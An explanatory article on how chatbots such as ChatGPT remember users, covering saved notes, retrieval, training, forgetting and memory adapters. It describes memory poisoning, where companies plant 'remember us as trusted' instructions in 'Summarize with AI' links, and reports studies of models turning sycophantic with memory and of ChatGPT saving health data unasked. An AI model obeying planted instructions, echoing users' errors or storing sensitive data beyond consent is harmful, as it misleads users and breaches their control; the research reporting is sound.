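Their denial rests more on the definition than on an experiment. A system without senses or emotions can't meet that definition, whatever its weights contain. A weaker definition would require only a record of a particular event that the system can tell apart from similar events and use for new purposes. Researchers can test for such a record, and models given ordinary training have so far done badly on those tests. The networks with the invented codes could recite a list they couldn't use, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini couldn't tell an event that happened from one that didn't. Hinton may be right that a network and a brain both rebuild what they report, but nobody has shown that a language model rebuilds an episode from its own training.

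## Does a chatbot learn from its conversations?

Suppose a user types "I am allergic to nuts", and a month later the chatbot suggests a birthday cake made without almonds. The company's software probably saved some text and put it back into the context window without changing the model's weights, though the user may well conclude that the chatbot has learned. The remark can reach a later answer in four ways, shown here as they work in ChatGPT.

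| Route | What changes | How long it lasts | Can the user see or delete it? | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context window | Activations | Until the remark drops out of the window or the chat ends | Yes, the remark is in the chat | No |
| Saved note | A list of notes in the user's account | Until the user deletes the note | Yes, but separately from the chat | No |
| Retrieval from past chats | The text that software adds to a later prompt | As long as the old chat or a summary of it exists | Only partly | No |
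| Later training | The weights of a later model | As long as that model is in use | No, though the user can opt out beforehand | Yes |

### Notes and old chats

OpenAI launched saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (June 2026). The model writes a short note, such as "User is allergic to nuts", for use in later chats. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ChatGPT can save such notes because the user asks or because they seem useful. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the note, and OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted note for up to 30 days.

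ChatGPT can also draw on old chats from which it saved no memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, in a version from mid-2026, gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. It says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail this way and recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, which would include an allergy.

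In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing this arrangement with a system it describes in *Dreaming*. A background process combines information from many chats into a summary and updates the summary over time, so that ChatGPT doesn't refer to last year's holiday as if it were coming up. By October the help page listed the older notes as "legacy" saved memories, and some users could switch between the two systems. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT could also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

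The newer system is harder to inspect. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may also be incomplete. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring something up less often without deleting it. To remove the remark about nuts completely, a user would have to delete the note and every chat or file that mentions the allergy, and disconnect any app where it appears.

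Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also have memory features. In February 2026, Copilot kept a list of saved facts across sessions, and users could view the facts, delete them one at a time or turn the feature off, according to Microsoft (2026).

### Training on the conversation

OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise or education accounts. OpenAI's help page explains how to delete notes, chats and files, but not how to remove a remark from a model that has already trained on it.

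Even if OpenAI trained on the remark, the new model would be unlikely to retain information about this user's allergy. Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce passages that appeared only a few times in training. The remark also identifies the user only as "I", and the same weights are used for everyone. Training on many such chats could change the model's general behaviour, for example by making it ask about allergies before it suggests a recipe.

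### Who decides what to save

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT had saved about real users. They recruited 80 people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The participants requested copies of their data, a right they have under the GDPR, the European data protection law, and donated them to the study. The researchers searched these records for uses of ChatGPT's note-writing tool and found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 people.

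Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a user's request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "store". They may have missed some, because the phrases they list are all English and 60% of the participants were from Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But a larger study of ChatGPT logs, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found almost the same share. In that study, direct commands prompted 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

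Saving notes without a request is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, although OpenAI also tells users that they are in control. Saving health information is harder to reconcile with its policy. Dash and colleagues report that, under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, including health information, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet 35% of participants had health information in their notes. It isn't obvious how ChatGPT should treat "I am allergic to nuts", which is health information but also resembles the dietary preferences that OpenAI gives as an example of something worth saving.

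Of the notes, 28% held personal data of some kind, which includes names, and 7% held data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) mistakenly describes the 28% as information the GDPR classes as sensitive. Both percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample.

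CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, tested memory deletion in July 2025 and found that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

### Notes that a company plants

A note can also come from someone other than the user. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens a chatbot with a request already typed in. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that some companies had added a second instruction to the request, such as one telling the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves the instruction, it will treat it as the user's own preference in later chats. Security researchers call this technique memory poisoning.

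Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and recipe sites. All the companies were legitimate businesses. Free software made the buttons easy to build. The most aggressive prompts contained a whole advertisement for the assistant to remember.

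These numbers count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked. The finding still shows a weakness of storing memories as text. A recipe site's instruction to recommend that site can be saved in the same list as the user's allergy, and the model then reads both.

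### Does memory make the answers worse?

A note may also accurately record a user's false belief. Suppose the user had written that roasting makes nuts safe for people with allergies, and the chatbot had replied that it doesn't. A note that says only "User believes roasted nuts are safe" would leave out the correction.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, June 2026) measured how notes like this affect later answers. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, they had language models write a conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then gave the question to a model in a new prompt, along with either the whole conversation or notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from it. Companies can add these memory products to their own chatbots.

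Their main measure was sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They calculated it as

sycophancy = share of questions the model got right on its own but then answered with the user's mistake

The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Science: accuracy | Science: sycophancy | Moral: accuracy | Moral: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
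| Nothing | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| Whole conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |

The four other models they tested also became more sycophantic. With Mem0's notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's view on 40.2% of the moral questions, compared with 1.6% when it had the whole conversation.

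The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. When the assistant in the conversation argued against the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 on moral questions fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also accepted the correction, it fell to 6.9%. Mem0 apparently recorded what the user said and dropped most of what the assistant said. Replacing its notes with a similarly compressed summary of both sides cut sycophancy from 41.0% to 12.8%. Across the three products, presenting the same notes as earlier chat instead of as memories also lowered sycophancy on moral questions, from 31.2% to 20.0%.

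The results don't show that memory makes chatbots inaccurate in general. On science questions, GPT-5.2 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy. The large losses were on moral questions, where the "correct" answer was the one most people would endorse and the note recorded a principle the user held. A model might reasonably treat that principle as a preference to respect, as it should a nut allergy. The study used invented conversations and tested separate memory products, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

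There is less evidence from real users. CJR describes research at MIT and Penn State in which several models were more sycophantic with memory on in their interactions with 38 people. The models also tended to mirror users' political views when explaining the news.

The problem may be worse in agents that write their own notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested 32 combinations of models and agent software on tasks in which a user makes a claim and later starts a new chat. All 32 sided with the claim more often after saving it, and the average rate rose to 68.1%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the difficulty as knowing when to use a memory. A user's nut allergy should affect a recipe but not an answer about how common nut allergies are.

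### Why fine-tuning on conversations causes forgetting

All these features leave the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have also tried to store information from conversations in the weights. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on each new conversation, but this can damage what it learned in earlier training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is w·x, and it has learned to give 1 for the input a = (1, 0), using the weights w = (1, 0). A new conversation then requires an output of 0 for a similar input, b = (0.8, 0.6). The network currently gives 0.8, so training subtracts 0.8b:

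w = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The output for b is now 0, as required, but the output for a has fallen from 1 to 0.36. Two weights are enough to store both facts, since w = (1, −1.33) gets both right. The network lost the old fact because it trained only on the new one. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the training, but doing this for every user after every chat is slow and expensive.

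In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 50 examples, including facts about invented words. With the examples in the context window, all four models recalled the facts perfectly. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all the weights on the examples for 20 steps, the models recalled 2% to 5% of the facts.

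Fine-tuning also made the models worse at using text in their context window. Llama 3.2 1B recalled 100% of the facts in its context window before it was fine-tuned on them, but 19.3% afterward. A gentler procedure might have done less harm. Combining fine-tuning with the context window worked best on a harder task, in which the model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them according to a rule it had inferred. Qwen3 4B reached 99.3% with both, compared with 66.0% using the context window alone and 32.3% using the weights alone.

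### A small weight update with the exact words

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, combined the two kinds of storage in a method they call CLAM. It leaves the original weights W alone and adds a small table of changes, known as an adapter, to one table in each layer's MLP:

W′ = W + αBA

Here α is a constant, and B and A are thin tables of numbers. If W has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it contains 18 million numbers. At the size Suri and Manocha used, B and A together contain only 88,000.

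No fine-tuning happens during or after a conversation. A second network, trained in advance on about 900,000 synthetic conversation histories, reads the model's activations for each session and updates a summary Q of fixed size:

Q_new = norm((1 − g) Q_old + g x)

where x is the information from the latest session, norm is a rescaling step and g is a number between 0 and 1. The network chooses a separate g for each part of the summary, so it can keep the part about the allergy (g near 0) while replacing the part about this week's travel plans (g near 1). It then converts the summary into the adapter.

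A fixed-size summary will lose exact names and dates, so CLAM also keeps the text of the conversations. For each question, it retrieves the five most relevant pieces of that text and puts them in the context window. The table shows how often three models answered correctly on LoCoMo, a test of 1,540 questions about ten very long conversations.

| Memory | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
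| Adapter only | 21.9% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Exact text only | 40.6% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Both | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.3% |

The adapter helped most when the search had missed the relevant text, adding 12 to 15 points. The full method also did better than Mem0 on all three models, though the lead on Qwen3 was small enough to be due to chance. The method took about 10 seconds to build its memory of a conversation, compared with 200 for Mem0.

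The advantage was less clear on LongMemEval-S, a test with longer histories and only 173 questions. The adapter added 1.7 to 6.4 points to retrieval, which could be due to chance. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight scored only 5% to 8% on this test, compared with 33% to 39% on part of LoCoMo. Suri and Manocha attribute the drop to the longer histories, but they also trained for two passes instead of eight, which probably explains some of it. They tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each new model needs its own second network.

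An adapter of this kind has a practical advantage over training the shared model on everyone's chats, because a company could give each user a separate one and rebuild it from the remaining conversations if the user wanted the allergy forgotten. An adapter would still be harder to inspect than a written note, because nobody can read "allergic to nuts" in a table of numbers. OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe anything like this for ChatGPT, and as of October 2026 there is no public evidence that any widely used chatbot updates its weights for individual users.
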